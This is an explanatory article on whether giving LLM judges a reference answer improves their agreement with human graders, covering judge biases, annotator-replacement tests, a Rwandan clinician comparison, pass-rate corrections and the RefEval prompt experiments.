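# Reference answers for LLM judges: whether they improve automated evaluation of alignment

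## What an LLM judge does and what a reference answer adds

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades the outputs of other language models. Developers use LLM judges to rank models on benchmarks and to supply feedback for training, because human grading is slow, costly and hard to reproduce. Most judges are given only the instruction and the answers to be graded. A reference answer is an example of a good answer to the same instruction, written by a person, a stronger model or the judge itself. It is added to the judge's prompt in the hope that the judge will agree with people more often. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 11 open models as judges in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* and found that references increased this agreement on average. "Alignment" in their title, as in most of this literature, means following instructions helpfully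 and accurately. It mostly leaves out honesty and the refusal of harmful requests.

Reference answers are older than LLM judges. BLEU (2002), a metric for machine translation, and ROUGE (2004), a metric for summaries, score a text by the words and word sequences it shares with a reference. This fails when two good answers may share very few words, so researchers who wanted to test chat assistants asked people to compare answers instead. Human comparisons were expensive, which led the makers of benchmarks such as VicunaEval and AlpacaEval to replace human annotators with GPT-4, according to the survey *Large Language Model Instruction Following* (2023). In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng and colleagues reported that strong judges agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other. These judges mostly worked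 without a reference, but researchers soon began using references again. In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023), Zeng, Yu and colleagues had the judge write its own answer before judging, an idea they took from Zheng's group. In *HREF* (2024), Lyu, Wang and colleagues gave judges answers written by people, which increased agreement by up to 3.2 percentage points.

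### One judgement, with and without a reference

Suppose a user gives two chatbots this instruction: "Write a one-sentence note asking my neighbour Sam to keep the music down after ten."

- Answer A: "Hi Sam, could you please keep the music down after ten?"
- Answer B: "Hi Sam! I hope you're having a lovely week. You have great taste in music, but these walls are thin, so would you mind turning it down a little in the evenings? Thank you so much!"

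A program pastes the instruction and both answers into a template. The template opens with a few criteria, such as precise compliance with the instruction and factual accuracy, and ends with the question of which answer is better. The judge may reply only with a label. If it replies "B", perhaps because B is warmer, it is wrong. The people who labelled this pair chose A because B runs to four sentences and leaves out "after ten".

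Now the program runs the template again with a reference in it: "Hi Sam, would you mind turning the music down after ten so that the children can sleep?" It also adds a line or two on how to use the reference and leaves the rest unchanged. The reference is the right length and includes the hour, and B looks long and vague beside it. Suppose the judge replies "A" this time. The pair counts as correct, and the result is attributed to the reference, since the rest of the prompt is the same. A test that keeps the two prompts as alike as possible is called a matched comparison.

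The same reference could also have misled the judge. It mentions sleeping children, which A does not, and a judge that looked for the closest wording might have marked A down for the omission. The prompt's instructions for using the reference therefore matter, and Shi and colleagues wrote a prompt called RefEval largely for that reason.

### Comparing, scoring and counting agreement

The judgement above is a pairwise comparison, in which the judge sees two answers and picks the better one. In pointwise scoring, the judge sees a single answer and gives it a mark, for instance from 1 to 5. Marks can be converted into preferences by choosing the answer with the higher mark. Shi and colleagues did this to check that references help in both formats. Reward models are trained to output a score, and *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for judges, converts their scores into preferences in the same way.

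Pointwise scoring takes fewer judgements than pairwise comparison. Five answers need five marks but ten comparisons, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers. Comparisons can also contradict one another, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) still argue for comparisons in *Aligning with Human Judgement*. They first tried to repair pointwise scores by rescaling them so that a judge gave high and low marks as often as people did. The average gap between the judge's marks and the human ones shrank only from 1.62 to 1.16 on a collection of stories, and grew from 0.78 to 0.86 on a collection of summaries. They concluded that judges applied different standards from people, rather than simply being too generous or too harsh, and that the difference mattered less when the judge only had to choose between two texts. Shi and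 colleagues work mainly with pairs for the more practical reason that the good human labels come in that form.

Judge accuracy is the share of answer pairs on which the judge picks the answer that human annotators preferred, so random guessing would score 50%. Accuracy is a stricter test than the one benchmark makers usually apply. *ReIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) points out that benchmark makers check whether the judge ranks whole models in the same order as people do, and many wrong verdicts can cancel out over hundreds of prompts. A judge may therefore rank models well but still be unreliable at deciding which of two particular answers is better.

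Judges are most useful on non-verifiable tasks, where no program can check the answer. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023) instead collects instructions that a program can check, such as a request for an email that ends with a postscript. A program could also count the sentences in the note to Sam, but it could not check whether the note is polite enough to keep the peace. The boundary is loose in practice, because the test sets that Shi and colleagues use for "non-verifiable domains" include some mathematics, coding and questions with one right answer.

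### Baselines, rubrics and source documents

Several other texts can sit beside the answers in a judge's prompt, and it is easy to take them for references.

A baseline answer competes with the answer being evaluated. On AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two common benchmarks, the judge compares each model's output with one from GPT-4, and the model scores by winning these comparisons. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes the Arena-Hard version, which has 500 difficult prompts, a GPT-4 judge and a baseline from a different version of GPT-4. A reference answer is not one of the answers being compared, so the judge never has to say whether a candidate beats it. The same text could serve as either, depending on the role the prompt assigns it. Lyu and colleagues kept the roles separate. One answer in each of their pairs came from a fixed baseline model, Llama-3.1-405B, and the human-written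 reference was not part of the pair. Arena-Hard combines the roles in its prompt. According to *JudgeBench*, the judge there writes its own answer before comparing the two candidates, so it has both a baseline and a self-generated reference.

A rubric is a list of criteria that a good answer must meet. For the note to Sam, the criteria might be that it is one sentence long, names the hour and is polite. A reference answer is one example of a good answer, so the judge has to work out which of its features matter. A sensible rubric would not include the children's bedtime. Judges can also use both. Zeng and colleagues had judges write a short list of criteria for the instruction and a reference answer, and then judge with both in the prompt.

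A source document is part of the task, so a summary has to be faithful to it. In *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2023) asked models to summarise news articles to specific instructions, for example as a timeline. GPT-4 dated one event to September 2021 where the article gave only the month. That is an error whatever any other summary says. An answer doesn't have to follow a reference in this way, because a second summary could pick out different but equally relevant facts and be just as good.

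### Averaging over both orders

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because it is shown first or second. To control for this, Shi and colleagues run every pair twice, swapping the answers the second time, and average the two accuracies.

On a pair where the judge goes by position alone, it picks the same slot both times. It is right once and wrong once, and so earns half a point. Let *p* be the share of such pairs, and suppose that on all the others the judge sticks to its verdict after the swap and is right with probability *a*. Its expected score is then

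*p*/2 + (1 − *p*)*a*.

Suppose a judge picks by position on a fifth of the pairs and is right on 85% of the rest. If the testers show each pair in both orders, the judge scores 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.78. If they use only one order, the score depends on where the better answers appear. A judge that favours the first slot would score 0.88 if the better answer always came first and 0.68 if it always came second.

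Averaging removes that luck, but the bias still lowers the score. The judge in the example could not get past 90% even if it were right on every pair where it reads the answers. A reference can therefore raise accuracy in two ways, by making the judge right more often when it reads the answers or by making it rely on position less often. If *a* stays at 0.85 and *p* falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the score rises to 0.815, although the judge is no better at telling good answers from bad ones when it reads them.

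Accuracy alone cannot separate the two effects, so Zeng and colleagues also report how often a judge gives the same verdict after the swap, which is 1 − *p* in the formula. This rate is high for most of their judges, but Falcon-180B with a reasoning step kept its verdict on only 12% of pairs, which limits its accuracy to at most 56%.

### The five sets of human labels

Shi and colleagues measured judge accuracy on 1,385 pairs from five sets. The last column below gives the calculated 95% sampling margin around a judge accuracy of 85%.

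| Set | Pairs | What the answers respond to | Annotator agreement | Margin at 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar-Natural | 100 | Everyday instructions | 90% | ±7 points |
| LLMBar-Adversarial | 319 | Instructions paired with one attractive wrong answer | 95% | ±4 points |
| MTBench | 200 | Conversations of several turns | 81% | ±5 points |
| InstruSum | 411 | Requests for a particular kind of summary | 100%, by selection | ±3 points |
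| HREF | 355 | Five kinds of everyday task | Not reported for this subset | ±4 points |

Both LLMBar sets come from Zeng and colleagues, who wanted pairs in which one answer is objectively better. For the Natural set, they took pairs from existing collections and edited or discarded those without a clear winner. For the Adversarial set, they looked for answers that sound good but don't follow the instruction. One method paired a polished answer to a similar but different instruction with a plainer answer that followed the original. They then ran four ChatGPT-based judges on each candidate pair in both orders and dropped the pair if most of the eight verdicts were right, so a weak judge can score below 50% on the Adversarial set. The agreement figures come from a small sample labelled by two of the paper's authors who had not built the set. They agreed on 18 of 20 Natural pairs and 57 of 60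 Adversarial ones.

MT-Bench uses 80 prompts in eight categories, including writing, roleplay, mathematics and coding, with labels from experts. Shi and colleagues use 200 comparisons without ties. Zeng and colleagues quote 63% agreement for MT-Bench, well below the 81% in the table. The removal of ties probably explains much of the difference.

InstruSum shows perfect agreement because the test includes only pairs of summaries on which the annotators agreed completely. In the original summarisation study, Liu and colleagues collected five summaries for each of 100 combinations of article and request, and three human rankings of each group of summaries. On overall quality, the annotators reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. Each group of five summaries makes ten possible pairs, or 1,000 in all, and 411 of these are in the test.

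The HREF pairs cover classification, questions about a given text, extraction, free writing and rewriting. Shi and colleagues left out brainstorming and open questions, partly because those tasks are more subjective. In the full collection of 1,752 pairs, Lyu and colleagues found that a single annotator agreed with the majority of three others between 66% and 74% of the time on the five included kinds of task. Their annotators never saw the human-written reference, so if a judge does better with it, the reason cannot be that the reference influenced the labels.

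All five sets test instruction-following and general answer quality, and none was built to test harmlessness. They also lean towards clear cases, because their makers or users removed ties, disputed pairs or the more subjective tasks. So judges will probably agree with people less often on ordinary chatbot answers.

Shi and colleagues weight each set equally in their headline averages, so one LLMBar-Natural pair counts about as much as four InstruSum pairs. LLMBar-Natural also has the widest margin of error. A score of 85% on its 100 pairs is compatible with anything from 78% to 92%, and running each pair in both orders adds no new pairs. For one judge's average over all five sets, they report intervals of roughly 2 points either way. Differences between two prompts are somewhat easier to establish than these margins suggest, because both prompts are tested on the same pairs and an unusually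 hard batch lowers both scores.

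## How reliable LLM judges are without a reference

A reference answer can only help where a judge would otherwise go wrong, so its value depends on how often that happens. Estimates of how often depend on what is checked, and consistency checks can miss errors. A judge that always picks the longer answer will keep its verdict when the answers swap places, and will never prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, but it would choose the wrong note to Sam every time because that note is longer.

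To measure a judge's accuracy, testers need to know the right answers, but on non-verifiable tasks they usually have only human labels, and people disagree. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) found that GPT-4o matched the experts' majority vote on 68% of MT-Bench comparisons, while any two experts agreed with each other on only 66%. These figures don't show that GPT-4o is as good as an expert, because a majority vote is usually less noisy than one person's label. GPT-4o also failed the stricter test described below.

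### Agreement with people and with known answers

Raw agreement also depends on the mix of answers in the test. Suppose that 90 of 100 answers are acceptable. A judge that passes everything agrees with people 90% of the time and never catches an error. Google gave a similar warning in guidance on auditing LLM judges, as Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, and recommended measures that correct for chance. Cohen's kappa is one of these:

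kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If 90% of answers are good, a judge that passes every answer is right 90% of the time. Its expected agreement by chance is also 90%, so its kappa is 0. Measuring accuracy on pairs shown in both orders avoids this problem, because guessing scores 50% regardless of the share of good answers.

Some test sets have objectively correct labels, which removes the human disagreement. JudgeBench pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one on hard questions in fields such as mathematics and coding. When it came out in 2024, GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing, while o1-preview, an early reasoning model, chose correctly about three-quarters of the time. Both models are now old, but the gap between them shows that a single accuracy figure for "LLM judges" can be misleading.

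Results for open-ended work vary just as much. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, the best judge scored clinical summaries with a detailed rubric and reached an intraclass correlation of 0.818 (1 is perfect agreement) with human graders. A review, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), describes agreement between judges and experts as moderate to strong. The study from Rwanda discussed below found much weaker agreement.

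### Position, length and family

Position bias is the easiest error to measure, because the tester only has to swap the order of the answers. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this with 1,120 pairs of answers in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of pairs, Qwen3-4B on 44.4% and Llama-3-8B on 76.2%. These figures overstate how often a judge goes by position alone, because they also count pairs where the judge declared a tie in one order and picked a winner in the other.

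A common remedy is to record a tie whenever the judge picks different winners in the two orders. But the judge's choice may change with the order because the difference between the answers is small but real. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) warns that methods that turn moderate differences into ties may hide genuine improvements.

Length bias is harder to isolate, because a longer answer may deserve its higher mark. To account for this, *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) compared five LLM judges with six Rwandan clinicians who graded the same answers to medical questions. For each extra unit of standardised length, the odds of a higher mark rose by a factor of 1.20 for the clinicians and 3.38 for Gemini-2.5-Pro. Length affected GPT-5's marks no more than the clinicians'. The prompt told all five judges to ignore length, but this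 evidently did not work for Gemini.

The same study measured whether judges favour answers from their own model family. Gemini's odds of giving a higher mark were 1.66 times as high when the answer came from another Gemini model, and GPT-5's were 1.23 times as high for its own family. MedGemma, a medical model from Google, was slightly less likely to give its own family higher marks. Clinicians had the strongest preference, with odds 2.65 times as high for answers written by other clinicians. Part of that may be good judgement, since a local clinician may know better what a Rwandan health worker can use. The same doubt applies to the models, because an odds ratio alone can't separate favouritism from a real difference in quality.

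### Judges that contradict themselves

Judges are less consistent when the answers are close in quality. For the harder half of their test, Feng and colleagues took six answers to each question from a single model, Gemini-2.5-Flash. Even the best judges, Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5, did not keep a stable preference in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. Developers who train a model on a judge's verdicts face this harder task, because they typically ask the judge to compare several attempts by the same model.

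Feng and colleagues attribute much of the inconsistency to what they call situational preference, where the judge applies a different standard to each pair of answers to the same question. When judges first wrote a rubric for the question, inconsistency from changing the order of the answers fell by 16.1%, and contradictions across whole sets of answers fell by 11.0%. A reference answer could plausibly make a judge more consistent in a similar way, because it too stays the same from pair to pair.

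Human graders in the study were also inconsistent, reaching an inconsistency of 33% on complex tasks, which is worse than the best LLM judges. This weakens human labels as a standard, but it doesn't make the more consistent judge right. Feng and colleagues did, however, find that consistency tends to go with performance. Across thirteen models, the rank correlation between the two was about 0.8 on LLMBar's adversarial pairs and 0.9 on RewardBench 2, another benchmark with known labels. Consistency is therefore an easy first check on an ordinary judge, but it would be a poor training target, since a judge that always picks the longer answer would be perfectly consistent.

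Changing the format of the question can also change the verdict. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-70B score answers from 1 to 5 and also compare them in pairs. The scores and the comparisons conflicted on 23.32% of pairs. In a further test, the model's comparisons contradicted each other in 15.22% of small groups of answers. Such contradictions include preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, or rating A equal to B and B equal to C but preferring A to C.

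Many of these conflicts are less serious than they sound, because a five-point scale leaves no room for small differences. If the judge gives two answers a 4 and then prefers one of them, that counts as a conflict. Wang and colleagues therefore ask the judge for a mark out of 100 and average the possible marks, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. If the probability is split between 80 and 90, the score falls between them. For pairs, they add up the probabilities of each outcome over both orders and choose the most probable one. Conflicts between scores and comparisons fell to 14.89%, and contradictions within groups to 4.40%.

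Accuracy, measured as the share of pairwise verdicts that exactly matched the human-checked label, also rose, but by less. The gain was 1.19 to 6.85 percentage points, depending on the judge's size. Much of the contradiction had come from rounding and ties, and removing it did not correct most of the judge's mistaken preferences.

### When a judge may replace an annotator

People agree far more on some tasks than on others, so no fixed level of agreement is good enough for every task. The alternative annotator test from Calderon and colleagues instead measures whether the judge is as good a choice as one more human annotator. It needs at least three human annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 labelled items.

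The test sets aside one annotator, say Ana, and uses the other annotators' labels as the standard. For each item, it compares the share of the others who agree with Ana to the share who agree with the judge. Whichever has the higher share gets a point, and both get one if they tie.

Suppose that over 100 items they do equally well on 65, Ana does better on 20 and the judge does better on 15. Ana has 85 points and the judge has 80, so her lead is 0.05 per item. The judge also gets an allowance, *ε*, because its labels are cheaper. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 when the annotators are crowd-workers, 0.15 when they are skilled and 0.2 when they are experts. A *t*-test then checks whether Ana's lead is reliably smaller than the allowance:

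*t* = (0.05 − *ε*) / (*s*/√100).

Here *s*, about 0.59, is the standard deviation of the per-item differences between Ana's points and the judge's. If Ana is an expert, *t* is −2.5 and the judge wins, but if she is a crowd-worker, *t* is only −0.8, which is too weak to count as a win. The test repeats the comparison with every annotator and corrects for the number of comparisons. Researchers may use the judge in place of people if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

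A judge can therefore pass while doing slightly worse than the people it replaces, and the allowed gap is largest when those people are experts. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the labels are for.

Calderon and colleagues ran the test with six models on ten datasets. At least one model passed with at least one style of prompt on every dataset except MT-Bench, the one closest to the usual work of an LLM judge. On SummEval, a collection of graded news summaries, no model passed with a plain prompt. Two passed when the prompt included four examples with human marks, probably because the examples showed them how people used the scale. Asking the judge to reason step by step made results worse in 45% of cases.

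These were models from 2024 or earlier, and the MT-Bench sample was small. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) evaluates 18 models, including more recent ones such as Gemini-3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6. It also changes the test, because the original needs the same people to label every item and many datasets divide the labeling among a crowd. The new version draws three human labels for each item and replaces one of them with the judge's. Over many random resamples, it compares agreement within this mixed panel with agreement among the three people. The judge passes if the data rule out, at the 5% level, an increase in disagreement of 10% or more.

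Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset when they reasoned step by step. The count rose to 95 when Omar and colleagues used each judge's best prompt, which is generous because it gives the judge several attempts. Gemini-3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one prompt, while GPT-5.6 Terra passed on 8 of 17. The task mattered at least as much as the model. All the judges passed when identifying the sentiment of a set of restaurant reviews. None passed on a dataset about loneliness, although people agreed with one another almost perfectly on it (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.90). Replacing one person with the best judge reduced the agreement to 0.61.

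Passing the test means little when the human annotators hardly agree with one another. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only where agreement is at least 0.2, and most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs fall below that threshold. MultiPref, a dataset of preferences between chatbot answers, meets it with an agreement of 0.28. Agreement rose to 0.33 when Gemini-3.1 Pro replaced one annotator.

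Higher agreement could still reflect a shared mistake, so a check against known answers is useful. One of the datasets is a collection of small photographs with established labels, which people get right 94% of the time. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that did at least as well as people, eight passed the test, while none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works when the question has a clear answer, but judging advice is a very different task from naming the object in a photograph.

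### Clinicians and judges in Rwanda

The study by Williams and colleagues is a harder test, because the judges had to grade advice for a setting that their training data probably covers poorly. Community health workers submitted questions that simulated requests for clinical advice, and five language models and local clinicians answered them. The study took 524 query-response pairs from this material, 416 in English and 108 in Kinyarwanda. Clinicians graded each answer from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria, such as agreement with medical consensus, likelihood of harm and understanding of the local context. They graded independently, then met to discuss any marks more than one point apart.

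A judge counted as matching the clinicians on a criterion if its average mark was within 0.2 points of theirs with 95% probability. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching them on four of the 11 criteria. MedGemma matched them on three, and GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, on none. GPT-5 was consistently too harsh and Gemini-2.5-Pro too lenient, though a harsh judge can still rank answers well. These differences fit a 2023 prediction in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that absolute scores would shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge changed.

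The individual marks are more worrying than the averages. LLM judges agreed with each other (mean kappa 0.53) more than clinicians did (0.32), and agreement between a judge and a clinician was lowest (0.22). If the clinicians are right, some of what the judges agreed on was wrong. The clearest case is demographic bias, where nearly every judge gave nearly every answer a perfect mark but the clinicians saw problems in some of them.

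Shared errors also limit what a panel of judges can achieve. Williams and colleagues combined the judges, choosing weights to fit the clinicians' marks as closely as possible, and the best combination matched the clinicians on five criteria instead of four. Averaging can balance a harsh judge against a lenient one, but it can't detect a problem that all the judges missed.

OpenAI reported a much better result for HealthBench, its own medical benchmark, where GPT-4.1 matched human graders on all 34 criteria. According to Williams and colleagues, HealthBench's criteria were specific to each case, and the judge only had to say whether the answer met them. A criterion such as "mentions the correct dose" is easier to apply than a five-point scale for medical consensus. The judges in Rwanda had a general rubric and four graded examples, and Williams and colleagues think that adding local guidelines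 to the prompt might narrow the gap. They also point out that when a judge disagrees with clinicians, the judge may sometimes be right.

Developers keep trying to use LLM judges because they are cheaper than clinicians. Grading an answer cost $9.17 with a clinician and about $0.12 with Claude. The gap between Claude's grades and the clinicians' was slightly larger in Kinyarwanda than in English, and the gap grew most for MedGemma.

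### Correcting a pass rate for judge errors

If a developer knows how often a judge errs, some of the damage is repairable. Benchmarks often report the share of answers that the judge passes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains why this share is usually biased. Let sensitivity be the share of good answers that the judge passes and specificity the share of bad answers that it fails. The judge passes most of the good answers and, by mistake, some of the bad ones:

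observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 passes 70% of a model's answers, the true rate is 0.5/0.7, or about 71%. The two kinds of error happen to almost cancel here. With the same judge, an observed 40% means a true rate of 29%, and an observed 85% means 93%. The judge makes weak models look better and strong ones look worse, so the real gap of 64 points between the last two models appears as 45.

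The formula corrects the average but not the individual verdicts. A developer can't use it to find out which passes were mistakes, so it is little help for training a model on those verdicts.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that comparisons between models need extra care because the judge's error rates may differ from one model to the next. Suppose two models both have a true rate of 71%, but the second writes more convincing wrong answers, so the judge's specificity on them is 0.7 instead of 0.8. The judge will pass about 73% of the second model's answers and 70% of the first's. A developer who corrected both results with the judge's error rates on the first model would mistake this gap for a real lead, and the correction would widen it from 3 points to 4.

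The judge's error rates are also estimates. Suppose people label 100 answers and find 30 bad ones, and the judge caught 24 of those. Its specificity is 0.8, but with only 30 cases the 95% interval runs from about 0.63 to 0.90. If everything else stays fixed, the corrected pass rate could be from 62% to 75%. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses error rates from such a small sample in a statistical test, to limit the risk of certifying a model that doesn't meet the required standard.

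Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) propose a different approach in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*. The usual correction estimates the judge's error rates first and then treats them as known. Their method estimates the error rates and the model's failure rate together, from a small set of answers with human labels and a much larger set that only the judge has graded. Let *θ* be the failure rate, *t* the share of failures that the judge flags and *f* the share of good answers that it flags by mistake. In the small set, an answer can be

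- a failure that the judge flags, with probability *θt*;
- a failure that it misses, with probability *θ*(1 − *t*);
- a good answer that it flags, with probability (1 − *θ*)*f*;
- a good answer that it passes, with probability (1 − *θ*)(1 − *f*).

In the large set, only the flags are visible, and the probability of a flag is *θt* + (1 − *θ*)*f*. The method searches for the values of *θ*, *t* and *f* that make all the counts together most likely.

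With few human labels, this search can produce implausible error rates. Shen and colleagues therefore confine *t* and *f* to ranges calculated from the human-labelled set. In the example above, where the judge caught 24 of 30 failures, *t* would have to lie between roughly 0.70 and 0.86. The ranges narrow as the number of labels grows. They are 75% intervals, so they will sometimes exclude the true value and bias the estimate. Shen and colleagues accept this bias because the ranges also make the estimate vary less from sample to sample.

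The gains are modest. The method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, which makes the typical error less than 5% smaller. A version that estimates separate error rates for the judge's more and less confident verdicts did better, with a mean squared error up to about 30% below that of the strongest alternative. The benefit was largest when there were few human labels. Both versions assume that the two sets of answers come from the same model, so a developer needs fresh human labels for each new model.

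In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved that if a judge is no more accurate on a task than the model it grades, no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The savings in their experiments were even smaller. This limit matters most for the newest models, which may be better than any judge available to grade them.

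## How the reference is put into the judge's prompt

A reference answer, unlike a statistical correction, can change the judge's individual verdicts, but how much it helps depends on the rest of the prompt. Shi and colleagues gave 11 judges the same GPT-4o reference answers in several different prompts. Adding the reference to an older prompt increased accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. Adding it to their own prompt, with instructions for using it, increased accuracy by 5.4 points.

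### Four prompts for the same reference

LLMBar-Ref is the plainest of the four main prompts. Zeng and colleagues wrote its template for judges that produce their own reference, and Shi and colleagues pasted in GPT-4o's answer instead. The template starts with a few general rules for the judge, which are to check first whether an answer carries out the instruction precisely, to count both missing and surplus content against it, and to ignore the order of the answers. The instruction, the two answers and the reference follow in that order. The reference is labelled as the work of "a strong AI assistant", but the prompt contains no instructions for using it.

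Lyu and colleagues gave more guidance in HREF-Ref. Their prompt has five questions, about precision, helpfulness, natural language, accuracy and personal taste. For precision, natural language and accuracy, the judge also has to compare each answer with the reference, checking whether the answer follows the instruction (especially one that sets a length or format), whether the language is natural, and whether the facts and numbers are right. The questions about helpfulness and taste don't mention the reference, and for taste the judge simply picks the answer it prefers.

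In HREF-Ref, too, the reference comes after the answers, under the heading "Human Response". That heading was accurate in Lyu's own work, where people wrote the references. Shi and colleagues print a template with the same heading, although GPT-4o wrote the text below it.

Shi and colleagues argue that such prompts treat the reference as "supplementary information", and they wrote RefEval to make it central. RefEval opens with the statement that the reference is "effective and factually correct", and the reference itself comes between the instruction and the two answers. The judge has to use it in three ways:

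- check the facts in each answer against it;
- work out what makes it a good answer, and see how closely each candidate matches it;
- discourage content that goes beyond it.

The remaining criteria are precise instruction-following, factual accuracy and brevity. The rules in LLMBar-Ref list harmlessness only as a secondary consideration, and RefEval omits it.

The instruction about extra content may counteract the length bias described earlier. Prompt writers can tell the judge to favor brevity without giving it a reference, but the judge then has to estimate how much content each instruction requires. The benefit depends on the reference being a sensible length. If GPT-4o had written Sam a four-sentence note, the same instruction would do little to stop the judge from choosing the long answer B.

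With RefMatch, the judge picks the answer that is more similar to a "ground-truth" reference instead of the better answer. Several rules are meant to prevent simple word-matching. The instruction determines what counts as a match, and shared words or formatting count for nothing if the answer fails to do what the user asked. Before comparing, the judge also has to identify the essential parts of the reference, in effect deriving a short rubric from it. For the note to Sam, the essential parts would be the single sentence and the hour. One drawback is that the judge has no obvious way to credit an answer for improving on the reference, because the final question is only about similarity.

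### The main experiment

The 11 judges are open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and GLM families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Shi and colleagues chose models less capable than GPT-4o to test whether a stronger model's answers could help weaker judges. GPT-4o wrote the references for all five sets, although the HREF pairs come with human-written ones. Each judge saw all 1,385 pairs in both orders, so the average for each prompt is based on about 30,000 verdicts. The judges used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next piece of text. This removes random variation in a judge's verdicts between runs.

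The table shows average accuracy for the main prompts and for two variants discussed below. Ref-Free is the reference-free prompt that Shi and colleagues wrote as a baseline for RefEval.

| Prompt | Position of the reference | Instructions for using it | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar-Base | No reference | – | 72.3% |
| HREF-Base | No reference | – | 72.5% |
| Ref-Free | No reference | – | 73.7% |
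| LLMBar-Ref | After the answers | None | 74.0% |
| HREF-Ref | After the answers | Compare on precision, naturalness and facts | 74.8% |
| RefEval-Rules | After the answers | See what a successful answer looks like | 75.2% |
| RefMatch-Rules-CoT | After the answers | Explain, then pick the closer answer | 76.2% |
| RefMatch | Before the instruction | Pick the closer answer | 77.7% |
| RefEval | Between instruction and answers | Check facts, match quality, discourage extra content | 79.1% |

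RefEval did significantly better than every other prompt in the main comparison, including RefMatch. The gains were largest for the weaker judges.

Two methods that use no outside reference scored close to LLMBar-Ref and HREF-Ref. In Prepair, the judge writes down the faults of each answer separately and then compares the two. It scored 74.0%, the same as LLMBar-Ref. In Self-Metric-Ref, which scored 74.6%, the judge writes its own criteria and its own reference before judging. An answer from GPT-4o with little or no guidance therefore helped these judges about as much as some extra preparation did. The preparation requires several steps for each verdict, while a judge with a finished reference needs only one.

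These figures come from the February 2026 preprint, which Shi and colleagues labelled the final version for ICLR, a machine-learning conference. In the proceedings abstract, they no longer describe reference-guided judges as soft "verifiers", meaning stand-ins for a program that checks answers. They also left out some average gains from training, but the remaining training scores are the same. Neither abstract gives figures for judge accuracy.

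### Separating the reference from the wording

The headline gain that Shi and colleagues report is 6.8 points, from 72.3% with LLMBar-Base to 79.1% with RefEval. But these two prompts have different criteria, so the reference can't take credit for the whole gain. Ref-Free has nearly the same criteria as RefEval and divides the gain into two steps:

79.1 − 72.3 = (73.7 − 72.3) + (79.1 − 73.7) = 1.4 + 5.4.

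The first 1.4 points come from better wording without a reference. The other 5.4 come from the closest thing to a matched comparison for RefEval, in which the judges' error rate falls by about a fifth, from 26.3% to 20.9%.

Even the 5.4 points reflect the combined effect of the reference, the instructions for using it and the assurance that it is correct, because RefEval adds all three. Isolating the reference's effect would require a third prompt that adds only the reference to Ref-Free, and Shi and colleagues don't report one.

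The older prompts give some idea of what it would show. The reference added 1.7 points to the LLMBar prompt and 2.3 to the HREF prompt, although the HREF version also adds the comparisons described above. If a bare reference also added about 2 points to Ref-Free, the instructions would account for the other 3 or so. This is a rough estimate, and the two effects may not simply add up, because instructions for using a reference are useless without one and a weak judge may get little from a reference without instructions.

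Shi and colleagues conclude that a reference needs explicit instructions. The results fit this, but HREF-Ref contains explicit instructions for three of its five questions and still scored 4.3 points below RefEval, so the choice of instructions also matters. RefEval, unlike HREF-Ref, discourages content beyond the reference and has no question about taste, and either difference could be important. A judge that relies on taste may prefer the polished wrong answers in LLMBar-Adversarial, and HREF-Base scored only 54.0% on that set.

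The smaller gains, of 1.7 and 2.3 points, are also uncertain. Shi and colleagues tested for significance only against RefEval, so they don't report whether these gains differ significantly from zero. The 95% intervals overlap in both cases. For the LLMBar prompt, they run from 70.9% to 73.8% without the reference and from 72.7% to 75.4% with it. The gains could still be real despite the overlap, since both prompts were tested on the same pairs.

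An earlier experiment on the HREF prompt also suggests a small gain. When Lyu and colleagues tested four judges with human-written references, agreement with people rose by 1.6 to 3.2 points for three judges and fell by 1.9 points for the smallest judge. They measured agreement differently, comparing each verdict with the majority of three annotators and allowing ties, so the sizes of the changes aren't strictly comparable.

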